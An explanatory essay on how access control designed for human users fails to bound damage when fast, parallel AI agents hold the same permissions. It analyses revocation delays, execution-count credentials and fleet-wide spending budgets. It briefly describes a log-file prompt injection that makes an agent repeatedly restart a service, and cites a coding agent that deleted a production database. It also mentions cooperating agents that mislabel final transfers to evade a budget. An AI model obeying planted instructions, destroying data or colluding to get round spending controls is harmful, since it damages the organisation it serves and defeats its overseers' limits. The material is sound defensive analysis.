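# Why the same permissions carry different risk when held by fast, parallel AI agents

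## What does a permission control, and what does it assume about its holder?

Access control determines who may use a computer system's data and functions, and how. Most organisations designed theirs around employees. An administrator gives a person the access their job requires and withdraws it when they leave. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out its own actions, now work inside the same systems, often with access originally set up for a human. An agent that uses a person's login gets the same access as that person, but it may also act far faster, run as many copies at once, and keep going overnight. Whether this makes the same access more dangerous depends first on what the permission restricts and what its author could leave out because the holder was human.

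### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a support worker at a company with 100,000 customer records looks up accounts to answer questions and deletes the record of any customer who asks to leave. Each morning the worker types a password, and the system checks that this is the person it has on file, a step called authentication. Authorization is the separate decision about what that identity may do, such as whether this worker may delete this record. The decision is based on a permission, a rule that lets a given identity perform a given operation on a given resource. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial whose terms the field still uses, treat reading and writing as separate permissions. Similarly, the company can let the worker read records without letting the worker delete them.

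After the login, the system usually issues a token, a string of characters that the worker's browser attaches to every later request. Passwords, keys and tokens are all credentials, things a system accepts as proof of a permission. Most tokens stop working after a set time. Saltzer and Schroeder described passwords with an expiry date or a maximum number of uses, so that a stolen one would lose its value. An expiry time limits only how long a token works, so a one-hour token allows as many deletions as fit into the hour. An ordinary token also doesn't prove who is holding it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that any person or program that obtains such a token can present it.

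The standard rule for deciding how much access the worker should have is least privilege, the principle that every user and program should hold only the permissions the job needs. Strictly applied, this would confine the worker to the customers on today's list. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a design of this kind at Google, in which the system has information showing that a user's current assignment covers only customers A, B and C. Actual practice falls far short of this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that identities in the cloud systems it analysed used 1% of their permissions. The paper adds that the excess permissions persist because their holders mostly never use them. Such permissions do a company little harm as long as their holders leave them unused.

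### No clock and no counter

The classic form of the authorization check comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, who described it as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, roughly a user or a running program with its own set of powers. Each column stands for an object that needs protection, and each cell lists the operations that the row may perform on the column. For the support company, part of the matrix might look like this:

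| | Customer records | Billing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Support worker | read, delete | (none) |
| Auditor | read | read |

When the worker asks to delete a record, the system checks the cell, finds "delete" and allows the request. The cell contains no number that could change this result, so the system also allows the thousandth request, two hundred requests that arrive within a second, and requests from twenty programs that all use the worker's login.

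Large organisations rarely fill in such a table person by person. They define roles, which are bundles of permissions that match a job, and assign people to them. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) gave this idea its standard form. Its base model has four sets (users, roles, permissions and sessions), with one relation linking users to roles and another linking permissions to roles. Each session belongs to exactly one user, who activates some of their assigned roles, and the session carries every permission attached to those roles. Again, no element of the model measures quantity or pace. The paper states that "a user in this model is a human being." It notes that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots" but sets that possibility aside for simplicity. The model allows a user several sessions at once, which the paper describes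 as windows on a workstation screen.

These designers knew that permissions could be limited by count and by time. Sandhu and colleagues let an administrator add constraints to the base model, including a cap on the number of sessions a user has open. Lampson set his readers the exercise of writing a grading program that allows a student three tries. Saltzer and Schroeder described a file that opens only on weekdays between nine and four, and explained that its owner would have to program the restriction specially. Later models attach conditions such as the user's device, monitor a permission while it is in use, or put a price on it. Somebody has to think of and write each of these additions. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces sixty years of such models and finds that the unit of decision, a subject with a right over an object, has not changed since the access matrix.

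The early literature deals with speed in one place, password guessing. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. They thought that number might be adequate against an attacker who must type each guess at a terminal, but hardly any obstacle to a computer that tries a million a second and would exhaust the list in under half a second. Their account of permissions includes no similar calculation for the speed of a user who has already logged in.

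One reason may be that early designers expected little harm from a program that ran out of control. In the simplest of Lampson's systems, such a program "cannot do any damage", though it can waste resources, because each program can reach only its own data. An agent with permission to change shared systems can do damage, as a hypothetical case in *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows. An attacker plants an instruction in a log file, and an agent that reads the log repeatedly restarts a service. The agent has permission for every restart, but together the restarts keep the service down.

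### Limits that nobody wrote into the rule

The support worker's permission covers all 100,000 records. If a deletion takes half a minute, erasing them all would take about 830 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work. Long before then, the worker would get tired, lose focus, go home, wonder whether the instruction could be right, or worry about being fired. A colleague would probably ask what was going on. The matrix includes none of these limits, nor the worker's typing speed, though they all restrict what the worker can do with the permission.

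This list is an argument about what administrators could leave unstated while every permission holder was a person. It does not measure how much safety each item provided, and support for the individual items varies a good deal. The general idea is old: Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that a code of ethics, a contract or ignorance of computers could provide part of a system's protection.

The assumption that a permission's holder acts at human speed has the best support. Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, name three assumptions behind access control for people: most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter the rest, and humans act at a limited rate whether or not they are right. Valente and Zalewski write that Google's own earlier access model, BeyondCorp, assumed human users working at human speed. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of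 Speed*, puts the rate built into identity protocols at about one request a second. All three works propose a replacement for the older designs, so their writers have a reason to stress those designs' faults. Still, the statement about BeyondCorp carries some weight because it is Google's description of its own system.

Du and colleagues include fear of sanction in the same list, and Parkinson and colleagues write that "an agent has no fear of audit". Some deterrent remains because an employer can still discipline whoever put the agent to work, but that person may be asleep when the deletions happen.

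*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, holds that many security systems implicitly rely on people to notice anomalies and challenge recommendations. It adds that human attention is limited and that security staff often work under pressure, so attention is a real but unreliable safeguard. Systems also rely on colleagues as a check, and designers often made this assumption explicit. Under separation of duties, as Sandhu and colleagues explain it, a clerk and a manager must both take part before the company issues a cheque. Nobody wrote down the informal check that comes from having someone at the next desk. A second agent may be a poor substitute for either kind of check. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, giving an action and its review to two separate agents provides weaker guarantees than giving them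 to two people.

There is only indirect evidence that permissions rely on the holder's doubt. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that a user must follow before getting access, meant to allow human judgment about whether the access is needed. A designer who adds such a pause expects some people to decide against proceeding. Du and colleagues observe that agents may take permitted actions that a typical person would rarely take. But some agents can stop and ask their user how to proceed, so the difference between people and agents is one of degree.

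Only common sense supports the assumptions that a permission's holder keeps working hours and gets tired. The weekday file in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is slight evidence against the first, since its owner evidently could not rely on people staying away at night. Fatigue can reduce risk or add to it, because a tired worker eventually stops but makes more mistakes first.

### What an agent is, and whose credential it carries

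Definitions of an AI agent differ in breadth. NIST's project page on agent identity (2026) describes agents as software systems that use data and algorithms to perform tasks autonomously, which would include much older automation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, gives a more exact definition. It defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by taking actions based on decisions its model makes while running, whereas ordinary software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance.

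Suppose the support company tells an agent to clear the queue of account closures, without listing which records to delete. The agent reads the requests, searches for the matching records, decides which ones qualify and deletes them through the same database tools the worker uses. The company is the principal, the party on whose behalf and at whose risk the agent acts. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that there may be several ways to reach one goal and that permission for one need not cover another. For example, the agent could check the requests inside the company or send customer data to an outside service that does it better, but permission to read a record does not include permission to send it elsewhere.

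The agent needs a credential for all this, and the quicker of two ways to get one is to borrow the worker's. NIST reports that people now commonly hand their own credentials to agents. The agent then has all of the worker's permissions, including any the worker never used. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects an agent to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, using an older type of access token, and asks the agent to summarise the open issues in one project. The task needs two read-only tools, but the token gives the agent about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can access.

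Borrowing a worker's credential also hides the agent, because every request reaches the database and appears in the log under the worker's name. Sandhu and colleagues had warned that their limits on users work only if each user identifier corresponds to one human being. They were thinking of one person with two identifiers, but when a credential is borrowed, a single identifier covers a person and any number of programs.

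The other way is to give the agent its own identity, credential and permissions. The company can then choose to let the agent read but not delete, and can shut it off without locking the worker out. South recommends a version in which the agent proves which user it acts for and within what scope, while remaining distinguishable from that user. A separate identity does not slow the agent down, however. If the company gives the agent the support role, the matrix contains the same entry as before, and twenty copies of the agent may share the one identity.

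### Tempo and risk

Tempo is how much an actor can do in a given period. It depends on how fast each copy works, how many copies are working and how many hours they keep going. Parakhin argues that speed should be one of the basic quantities of security and calls it "a dimension absent from human-centric IAM [identity and access management] literature". Tempo is broader than speed, because a slow agent can still do a great deal with enough copies and time.

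If the copies share out the work and the database keeps up, the three parts multiply. With invented but modest numbers:

- The worker deletes two records a minute for seven hours, which makes 840 a day.
- Twenty copies of an agent each delete one record a second around the clock, which makes 1,728,000 a day.

The second figure is about 2,000 times the first because there are 20 copies, each works 30 times as fast as the worker, and their working day is about 3.4 times as long. In fact, the agents would run out of records after 83 minutes.

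Risk here means the chance of a harmful event times its size, and tempo can raise either one. If each deletion has a probability *p* of hitting the wrong customer, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* deletions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000, the worker's 840 deletions a day have about an 8% chance of including an error. A group of agents that clears a backlog of 10,000 closures in a little over eight minutes has about a 63% chance of making at least one error, but the worker would reach the same 63% after twelve days on the same backlog. For a fixed amount of work, then, tempo makes errors happen sooner but doesn't add to them, and an agent more accurate than the worker would make fewer. The chance does rise when speed leads the company to attempt more than it would have asked of a person, such as a nightly clean-up of the whole database.

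The agents can do more harm than the worker even when a mistake is equally likely. Suppose the instruction itself is wrong, so that "inactive" customers' records are deleted when only departed customers' records should be. This mistake is as likely with the worker as with the agents, and every deletion that results from it does harm. If somebody spots the problem after ten minutes, the worker has erased 20 records and the agents have erased 12,000. Carrying out the instruction more accurately doesn't help with this kind of error.

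The company may be able to restore those 12,000 records from a backup. But if the agents used the read permission to send the same records to a stranger, the disclosure is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it with acceptable effort or expense. Most administrators would have considered the read permission the safer of the two.

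## How does speed enlarge the damage one permission can do?

The 12,000 records that the agents erased in ten minutes come from multiplying a speed by a delay. Multiplying again by the cost of a lost record gives an estimate of the damage:

damage = harmful actions per second × exposure window × average loss per action

The exposure window is the time from the first harmful action until the permission stops working in practice. It includes the time people take to notice the problem and decide what to do, plus any delay before the system stops accepting the credential. The damage is also limited to what the permission can reach, which at the support company is 100,000 records.

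When the company gives the worker's login to an agent, the speed changes, but the ceiling and the cost of each lost record stay the same. The window probably stays about the same too, if the company relies on the same alarms and staff.

### Security measured in time

Building security engineers made similar calculations long before there were AI agents. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a Sandia Laboratories method for estimating the probability that guards can respond in time to interrupt an intruder. The method was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator.

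The security writer Winn Schwartau applied this reasoning to computer networks under the name time-based security, which Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998) describes. The central rule is P > D + R, where P is how long a protective measure holds off an attacker, D is how long it takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to react. A bank vault meets this rule if burning through the door takes longer than it takes for the alarm to sound and the police to arrive.

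In a later article, Schwartau argues that nobody can measure P for a computer network, because networks change constantly and new flaws keep appearing. The cautious course is to set P to zero, so that the exposure E, the time an attacker has free, equals D + R. For example, a jewellery store's window gives no protection against a hammer, so if the alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, the robbers have 121 seconds. For a network, Schwartau allows ten seconds for detection, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to get somewhere they can act, and two minutes for the repair. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and Schwartau asks administrators how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

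The damage an intruder can do with one permission depends on how fast they act. In 550 seconds, a person who needs ten seconds for each harmful action completes 55, while a program that completes 20 a second reaches 11,000.

The two versions of Schwartau's rule give different results in such a case. Deleting all 100,000 customer records would take the person about 278 hours and the program 83 minutes. If P is the time needed to empty the database, the company is secure against both, because both times are far longer than D + R, which is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. But in that time the program has erased 11,000 records. P > D + R suits a vault, where the thief gets nothing until the door gives way. The holder of a valid permission is already inside and can do harm with the first action, so the version with P set to zero applies.

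### Fifteen minutes at two speeds

Suppose the support company takes 15 minutes to notice a wrong instruction and shut off the login used to carry it out. A hurried worker who deletes a record every ten seconds makes 90 wrong deletions in that time. An agent that deletes 20 records a second makes 18,000, or 200 times as many. If each record costs $5 to reconstruct, the worker's mistake costs $450 and the agent's costs $90,000.

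To limit the agent to 90 deletions, the company would have to shorten the window by the same factor of 200, to 4.5 seconds. Schwartau's ten-second detector would be too slow even with an instant reaction, because the agent would delete 200 records before the alarm went off.

The company could get the same result by lowering the ceiling on how many records the permission covers. If it covered only the 90 customers on today's list, the agent would run out of records after 4.5 seconds, and the length of the window would no longer matter. This is least privilege, described in the previous section, and it becomes more valuable as the holder gets faster. Over 15 minutes, the hurried worker does no more damage with permission to delete the other 99,910 records than without it, while the agent deletes 17,910 more records.

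Twenty actions a second is realistic only for some work. An agent that runs its language model before every call may need a second or more per call. It reaches 20 a second by writing a short script that repeats the call, or by using a tool that handles many records at once. The database may also be slower than the agent. The speed in the formula is therefore the rate at which harmful actions succeed, which can be well below the rate at which an agent could send them.

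The 15-minute window is also realistic. Some credentials can keep working that long after someone deletes them, and noticing the problem takes additional time. Aikido Security tested this with Google API keys, which let programs use Google's services. The testers deleted a key and kept sending three to five requests a second until they had received no valid response for several minutes. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports that, in ten trials, the median window was around 16 minutes and the longest was 23. At 20 calls a second, 16 minutes is enough for 19,200 calls, or fewer if some of Google's servers reject the key earlier than others.

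Deleted keys stopped working much sooner on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Aikido recounts Eduard Agavriloae's finding that they kept working for about four seconds. That would leave half a second of the 4.5 seconds to notice the problem and decide to act. Four seconds was also long enough to create new credentials with the deleted key, which would give an intruder a new exposure window.

### Why a revoked credential keeps working

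Parakhin, an engineer at the identity software company Okta, published the fullest treatment of this delay in March 2026. Parakhin defines "velocity vulnerability" as V = v × TTL, where v is the agent's speed and TTL ("time to live") is how long a credential stays valid. This is the first half of the damage formula, with the window set to the credential's whole lifetime. In this worst case, the company revokes a permission just after issuing the credential, and the credential works until it expires. If the lifetime is 60 seconds, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests, an agent at 100 a second can make 6,000, and a system at 10,000 a second can make 600,000.

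The paper explains the delay by comparing credentials with computer memory. A processor keeps nearby copies of data it uses often, and those copies go out of date when another processor changes the original. Chip designers handle this with standard methods called coherence protocols. A token is likewise a copy of an earlier decision by the system that issued it. After that system revokes the permission, the agent still holds the old copy, and services may still accept it.

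Parakhin compares four ways of getting rid of the outdated copy:

- **Timed expiry:** the credential stops working when its lifetime ends, and nobody has to contact the agent. The number of unauthorised operations is at most v × TTL.
- **Periodic checks:** the credential's status comes up for review at set intervals. The bound is v multiplied by the sum of the interval and the network delay.
- **Immediate broadcast:** the authority sends out a cancellation at once and waits for confirmation. The bound is v × the network delay. An agent that is offline can hold up the process, or go on working with its old credential.
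- **Execution count:** the credential works for a fixed number of operations, n, and the agent must then obtain a new one. The bound is n.

The first three bounds grow with the agent's speed, but the fourth doesn't. Each credential allows n uses before it must be renewed. If the authority revokes the permission, the agent can still use whatever remains on its current credential, which is at most n operations. It must then ask for a new credential, and the authority refuses. A faster agent uses up the remaining operations sooner but doesn't get any more of them.

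Parakhin also maps the states of a standard memory protocol onto states of authorization. For instance, data that a processor may change corresponds to a permission that an agent may pass on to others. Parakhin claims that the two systems have equivalent structures and supports this by listing their transitions, without a machine-checked proof. The n-operation bound would hold even if the comparison failed, since it needs only a reliable counter and an authority that refuses renewal.

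Saltzer and Schroeder's limited-use passwords were an early form of the same idea. The OpenID Foundation proposed such credentials for agents in a white paper before Parakhin analysed them.

Execution-count credentials are easy to confuse with rate limits, which cap the number of actions in a period. If an agent is limited to one action a second and its revoked credential keeps working for 15 minutes, it can still perform 900 actions. With a 50-use credential, it can perform at most 50. But the 50-use credential doesn't restrain an agent until someone decides to stop it. Until then, an agent running 100 operations a second renews its credential twice a second, and the authority approves every renewal. A rate limit slows the agent from its first action, before anyone suspects a problem.

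### The simulation

Parakhin tested the four methods in a simulation that advances in steps called ticks, and ran each combination of method and scenario ten times. In the main scenario, one agent synchronises sales records at 100 operations per tick, and the authority revokes the agent's credential at the start. Credentials expire after 60 ticks, checks come every 23 ticks, the network delay is 5 ticks and the count is 50.

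The second scenario follows a compromised payment agent at a bank, with permissions passed down a three-level chain. Agents act on about half the ticks, and the revocation comes at tick 100. In the third, an agent suddenly jumps to 12 operations per tick, and a scoring system detects the change and revokes its permissions automatically. The average numbers of unauthorised operations were:

| Method | Upper bound | Sales records | Banking | Sudden burst |
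|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed expiry | v × TTL | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Periodic checks | v × (delay + interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Immediate broadcast | v × delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Execution count | n | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The paper's central result is the 120-fold difference between 6,000 and 50 in the sales scenario. All ten runs gave identical figures because nothing in this scenario is random. The match between prediction and result shows mainly that the code works as intended, since the program applies the same rules the formulas are derived from, though Parakhin takes it as confirmation that the bounds are exact. The ratio of 120 follows from the settings. It would have been 10 with a 600-use credential, or 2 with an expiry time of one tick.

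One of the matches isn't exact either. The scenario has a network delay of 5 ticks, so the bound for periodic checks is 100 × (5 + 23), or 2,800. The paper's comparison uses a delay of 1 tick and gets 2,400, the number the simulation produced. The simulated result is still within the correct bound, so the error doesn't weaken the main argument.

In the banking scenario, immediate broadcast did best and the execution count did slightly worse than timed expiry. This follows from the settings, since an agent that acts on half the ticks needs about 120 ticks to use a credential 60 times, and 120 ticks was also the expiry time. An execution count works much like an expiry time that gets shorter as the agent speeds up, so it adds little protection when the agent is slow. At one request a second, a 60-second expiry allows 60 requests, only slightly more than the 50 allowed by a 50-use credential.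 If an agent acts only once an hour, a 50-use credential stays valid for about two days. A credential that ends after 50 uses or 60 seconds, whichever comes first, would cover both cases.

The paper's largest ratio, 184, came from the third scenario and deserves the least weight. Parakhin set the expiry time at 3,000 ticks in a run that lasted 300, so the credential never expired. The figure of 2,950.8 counts what the agent did between the revocation, at about tick 54, and the end of the run. A run twice as long would have produced a ratio above 400.

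The execution count also seems to have benefited from the timing of the revocation. According to the published settings, the agent acted on 70% of the first 50 ticks, or about 35 uses, and about four ticks of the burst would have added 48 more. That would have left about 17 of its 100 uses when the revocation came, close to the simulated 16. If the credential had just been renewed, the agent could have made up to 100 unauthorised calls, and the ratio would have been about 30. Periodic checking benefited from timing too, since the checks were ten ticks apart but the credential survived less than two ticks after the revocation.

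Parakhin's position gives some reason for caution, because Okta's business is identity management and the description Parakhin published with the code mentions a commercial implementation being developed separately. However, the code is public, so anyone can change the settings and rerun it, and the paper states several of its limits.

The practical advice is less well supported than the bound. Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about ten operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials. The paper doesn't derive this threshold, and the formula doesn't give a speed at which expiry becomes unsafe. An agent running at 20 operations a second with a 4.5-second credential can make at most 90 unauthorised calls after revocation, which may be acceptable. The paper also recommends timed expiry for bulk updates of customer records, although timed expiry did far worse than the other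 three methods in its own simulation of such work.

### The price of frequent renewal

Frequent renewal adds overhead even when nothing goes wrong. Parakhin calculates that a 50-use credential requires a renewal for 2% of operations and a 10-use credential for 10%. Below five uses, according to the paper, the overhead approaches that of immediate broadcast. Parakhin derived these percentages from a formula and didn't measure them in a working system.

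A credential that expires after 50 uses limits damage equally at any speed, but renewing it takes up a larger share of a faster agent's time. An agent that performs 100 operations per tick uses up the credential in half a tick. Assuming renewal takes one tick and the agent waits for it, the agent spends two-thirds of its time waiting. It could avoid the wait by renewing early, but it would then hold unused operations on two credentials at once, which would raise the limit on damage.

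Renewal also makes the agent depend on the authority. If the authority goes down, an agent with an execution count stops once it has used its remaining executions. This safely stops a compromised agent, but it also interrupts every other one. Heartbeat-renewed credentials, which expire unless renewed at short intervals, create a similar dependence. However, they limit only time, so a faster agent can still perform more operations between two heartbeats.

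### What the 50-use limit leaves open

Parakhin's bounds start at revocation, so they cover only the last part of what Schwartau calls reaction time and leave out detection, notification and the decision to act. Suppose the support company takes 14 of its 15 minutes to revoke the agent's permission, and the old credential keeps working for the last minute. At 20 deletions a second, the agent erases 16,800 records before the revocation and 1,200 after it. A 50-use credential cuts the 1,200 to 50, which lowers the total from 18,000 to 16,850, or by about 6%.

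The last minute can still matter. If the problem were detected automatically within a second or two, a one-minute delay in revocation would make up most of the exposure window, and an execution count would then prevent most of the damage. The value of an execution count therefore depends on how quickly a person or monitoring program decides to stop the agent.

The bound also counts all operations equally, even though 50 payments might empty an account and 50 reads of a public price list are harmless. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could save its remaining operations for the most damaging ones, and calls this an open problem. An administrator could set the limit n according to what the permission allows, such as hundreds of uses for reading public data and one or two for payments. But someone would then have to judge how harmful each kind of operation is, because the formula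 doesn't measure this.

Each credential also has its own use limit, so an agent with 20 credentials of 50 uses each could perform 1,000 unauthorised operations, and a group of agents could multiply that number. Revoking a credential may not stop everything that began with it. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a token may already have created another token or started a job that will run without it. One permitted use could therefore schedule a clean-up that deletes thousands of records after the original credential has stopped working. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking, when a lasting change takes effect, that the authority behind it still holds. This check could catch the scheduled clean-up, which a counter on the original token would miss.

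In Parakhin's simulation, each agent's own runtime, the software around the model, tracks the remaining uses of a credential and requests a renewal when they run out. A real system would have to keep that counter where the agent can't alter it. If several services accept the same credential, they also need a shared count, or the agent could make 50 calls to each of them.

Revocation also cannot undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang point out that it cannot recall information that has reached its recipient. Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents in its working context after losing its credential. If it holds a second credential that lets it send messages, it can still pass the records' contents on. For a read permission, even a perfectly enforced limit of 50 may allow 50 permanent disclosures.

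### When speed matters more, and when it doesn't matter

The harm from an action can depend on how closely it follows the previous one, which the damage formula doesn't capture because it uses an average loss per action. The agent in the previous section that keeps restarting a service is an example. If a restart takes 30 seconds, a person who restarts the service once an hour makes it unavailable less than 1% of the time, but an agent that restarts it every 30 seconds keeps it down continuously. Multiplying the number of restarts by the damage from one isolated restart would miss this lasting outage, which a slower actor with the same permission would never cause.

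Backups can instead make losses grow more slowly than speed. If the support company can restore its whole database with one procedure, recovering 18,000 records may take little more work than recovering 90. The loss would then be much less than 200 times as large, even though the agent is 200 times as fast as the worker.

Speed makes almost no difference when the permission covers very little. If it covers only 100 records, the hurried worker deletes 90 in 15 minutes and the agent deletes all 100.

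Speed doesn't increase the damage when a single call can do all of it. One command can delete a whole database table, transfer an account's entire balance, or reveal the key that protects everything else, and it does the same damage whether a person or an agent issues it. Cutting the exposure window to 4.5 seconds or limiting the credential to 50 uses wouldn't help, because the harm takes only one use. As an example of damage through outdated credentials, Parakhin cites a coding agent on the software platform Replit that deleted a production database. If one command was enough to delete it, neither the agent's speed nor the lifetime of its credential determined the size of the loss, but a permission that excluded that command would have prevented it.

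## What changes when many agents use a permission at once?

Several agents that act at the same time for one principal form a fleet. A fleet can work faster than a single agent, which the damage formula already accounts for. But the number of agents also affects whether the company's limits work, because a fleet can exceed a limit even when each agent stays within it.

### Individual limits add up

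Suppose the support company lets each agent refund up to $1,000 a day and can absorb $5,000 a day in mistaken refunds. Three agents can issue at most $3,000 in mistaken refunds a day, but twenty can issue $20,000, even if every agent stays within its limit and the system checks every refund correctly, because each check compares only one agent's total with that agent's limit. The company could keep the combined total to $5,000 by cutting each agent's limit to $250, but then no agent could issue a $300 refund, even on a day with no other refunds.

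*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates the same problem with fifty purchasing agents, each buying for one product line. Each agent has a rate limit and may spend up to $50,000 per order. The company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure, meaning money it can't get back, in a trading day.

The simulated day has 1,000 steps. On an ordinary step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase. Then news of a supplier's price rise reaches all fifty agents, and that chance goes up to 5% for 50 steps. The median purchase is about $15,000. On average the company can recover 75% of what it paid, and the rest counts as exposure.

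With only the individual limits in place, the fifty agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then kept the tolerance at $250,000 and changed the size of the fleet:

| Agents | Average exposure, as a multiple of the tolerance | The same figure divided by the number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the tolerance | |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.048 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 0.049 |
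| 1,000 | 48 | 0.048 |

With one budget for the whole fleet, average exposure stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every size.

### Would fifty people overspend too?

The last column of the table hardly changes. Each agent adds about $12,000, or 4.8% of the tolerance, so a fleet of more than about 20 agents exceeds the tolerance on average. The ratio for a thousand agents is 48, twenty times the ratio for fifty, because the tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the number of buyers grew. A company with twenty times as many buyers could probably bear a larger loss, and if its tolerance had grown in proportion, the ratio would have stayed at 2.4.

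The 2.4 is close to the value calculated from the settings. Fifty agents make about 24 purchases in the calm part of the day and 125 during the burst. The average purchase must be around $17,000, because the study puts routine demand at about 85% of the budget. A quarter of 149 such purchases comes to roughly $630,000, or 2.5 times the tolerance.

Fifty people with the same caps who answered the alert with the same purchases would create the same exposure as the AI agents. The simulation contains no language model, and each "agent" is just a probability of proposing a purchase. The tolerance covers the whole day, so 125 extra purchases count the same whether they take minutes or hours. Exposure rises so much because the alert raises everyone's demand on the same day. If it had reached only one buyer, the day's exposure would have been under $120,000.

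Companies faced this problem long before they had agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that operators already use quotas, approval limits and risk limits for whole trading desks, because individual permissions never guaranteed that the total would be safe. The practical difference may be that fleets of agents grow more easily than departments. A company that hires 950 more buyers also hires managers and sets department budgets, and the process takes months. Starting 950 more copies of an agent may involve none of this, so a limit set for ten agents can still be in force when there are a thousand.

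Speed does matter once the company tries to stop the buying. The study tested a circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet when observed losses reach the tolerance. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker had instant information, but reached 2.2 times when the information arrived 50 steps late. The delayed breaker was barely better than none, because the burst also lasted 50 steps and was nearly over before the breaker reacted.

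If the trading day lasts eight hours, 50 steps take 24 minutes. Suppose that fifty people needed four hours to make the 125 purchases that the agents made in 24 minutes. Their exposure would grow by about $146,000 an hour, so a breaker with the same 24-minute delay would stop them at around 1.2 times the tolerance, compared with 2.2 times for the agents. Tempo explains the difference, because the permissions and total demand are identical in both cases.

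Agents could also be more likely than people to respond to the same alert in the same way. The simulation assumes a common response, so it can't provide evidence of one.

### A budget for the whole fleet

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy, the irreversibility budget, caps a running total that all the agents share. Before a purchase goes through, software that the agents can't alter assigns it an amount and adds this to the total. If the result would exceed the budget, the software blocks the purchase or sends it to someone with authority to approve it. The software keeps separate totals for the agent, its workflow and the company, and a purchase must stay within the budget for each.

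The software charges each purchase's residual loss to the budget, meaning what the company would still be missing after refunds, cancellations and any other recovery. This loss is very small for a cancelled draft order and large for a signed long-term contract. Nobody knows in advance how much of a payment will come back, so the software charges an amount that the real loss should exceed only 5% of the time. In the simulation, this amount is 52% of the purchase price, so a $20,000 order uses $10,400 of the budget, although it loses only $5,000 on average.

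This caution explains why exposure settled at 0.48 times the tolerance. A budget of $250,000 at 52% covers about $480,000 of purchases, and a quarter of that is $120,000, or 0.48 times the budget. None of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance, which puts the true rate of overspending below about 1.3%.

The shared budget also limits an attacker who splits one large transfer into many small ones. Under individual limits, an entire $1.5 million transfer got through in pieces. The shared budget stopped it at $459,000, however small the pieces were, because the charge against the budget depends on the money at risk, not the number of payments.

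The budget also blocks or delays a good deal of work. Every routine purchase before the alert went through, but only 14% of the purchases in the burst did. Once the agents had used up the budget, ordinary purchases had to wait until it was renewed. The simulation doesn't measure what the company lost by waiting. If the price was about to rise, some of the blocked purchases would have saved money.

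A larger budget lets more purchases through but weakens the protection. With a budget of twice the tolerance, up to 33% of runs overspent. Two other adjustments worked better. When an authority could approve a limited number of extra purchases, 93% of the work after the burst went ahead, though this added $75,000 of exposure that someone had knowingly accepted. Giving each workflow its own budget stopped a rogue workflow from using up the others' allowance, and a normal workflow completed 89% of its work, up from 48%.

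### When the prices are wrong

The budget caps the total charges, so it protects the company only if the charges match the real losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler made the two differ in several ways.

The study first changed all the prices by the same factor. At half the correct price, 32% of runs overspent, almost the same result as doubling the budget, since either change lets twice as many purchases through. At four times the correct price, only 5% of the proposed work, measured by value, went ahead. The study recommends setting prices too high rather than too low, because blocked work is easy to notice, whereas losses from underpricing build up while the total still looks safe.

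Charging everything at full value would also be safe, but wasteful. In a mix of refundable and final payments, charging each type at its own rate let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on the face value of all payments. That advantage depends on accurate labels. When cooperating agents declared final transfers to be refundable, they moved $1.0 million and the fleet overspent in 77% of runs. The proposed defence is software that works out each action's type from the tool and the request, and charges anything it doesn't recognise at the highest matching rate.

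Correlated losses are harder to budget for. The 52% charge is calculated as if recovery on each purchase were independent of the others, but a price spike might lead every supplier to refuse cancellations at once. When the simulated trigger cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, the fleet overspent in 59% of runs, even though the running total stayed within the budget. This happened because each purchase in the burst lost 75% of its price on average but was still charged at 52%.

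Raising the charge during a burst helped only if the software detected the burst almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still overspent, and a delay of ten was no better than leaving the prices alone. As with the circuit breaker, the agents may finish buying before the correction arrives. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call pricing that accounts for such dependence the main open problem. They describe their work as a feasibility study that used prices they constructed themselves and no deployed system.

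### When every check passes

A shared total must also be up to date whenever an agent checks it. Suppose two agents share a balance of $1,000 and each tries to spend $800. The first reads the balance and finds enough money. Before the system records that payment, the second reads the same $1,000. Both payments go through, and the account is overdrawn by $600. With twenty agents, total spending could reach $16,000. Programmers call this a race condition. It occurs here even though the company set a limit for the whole fleet and the system checked every payment against it.

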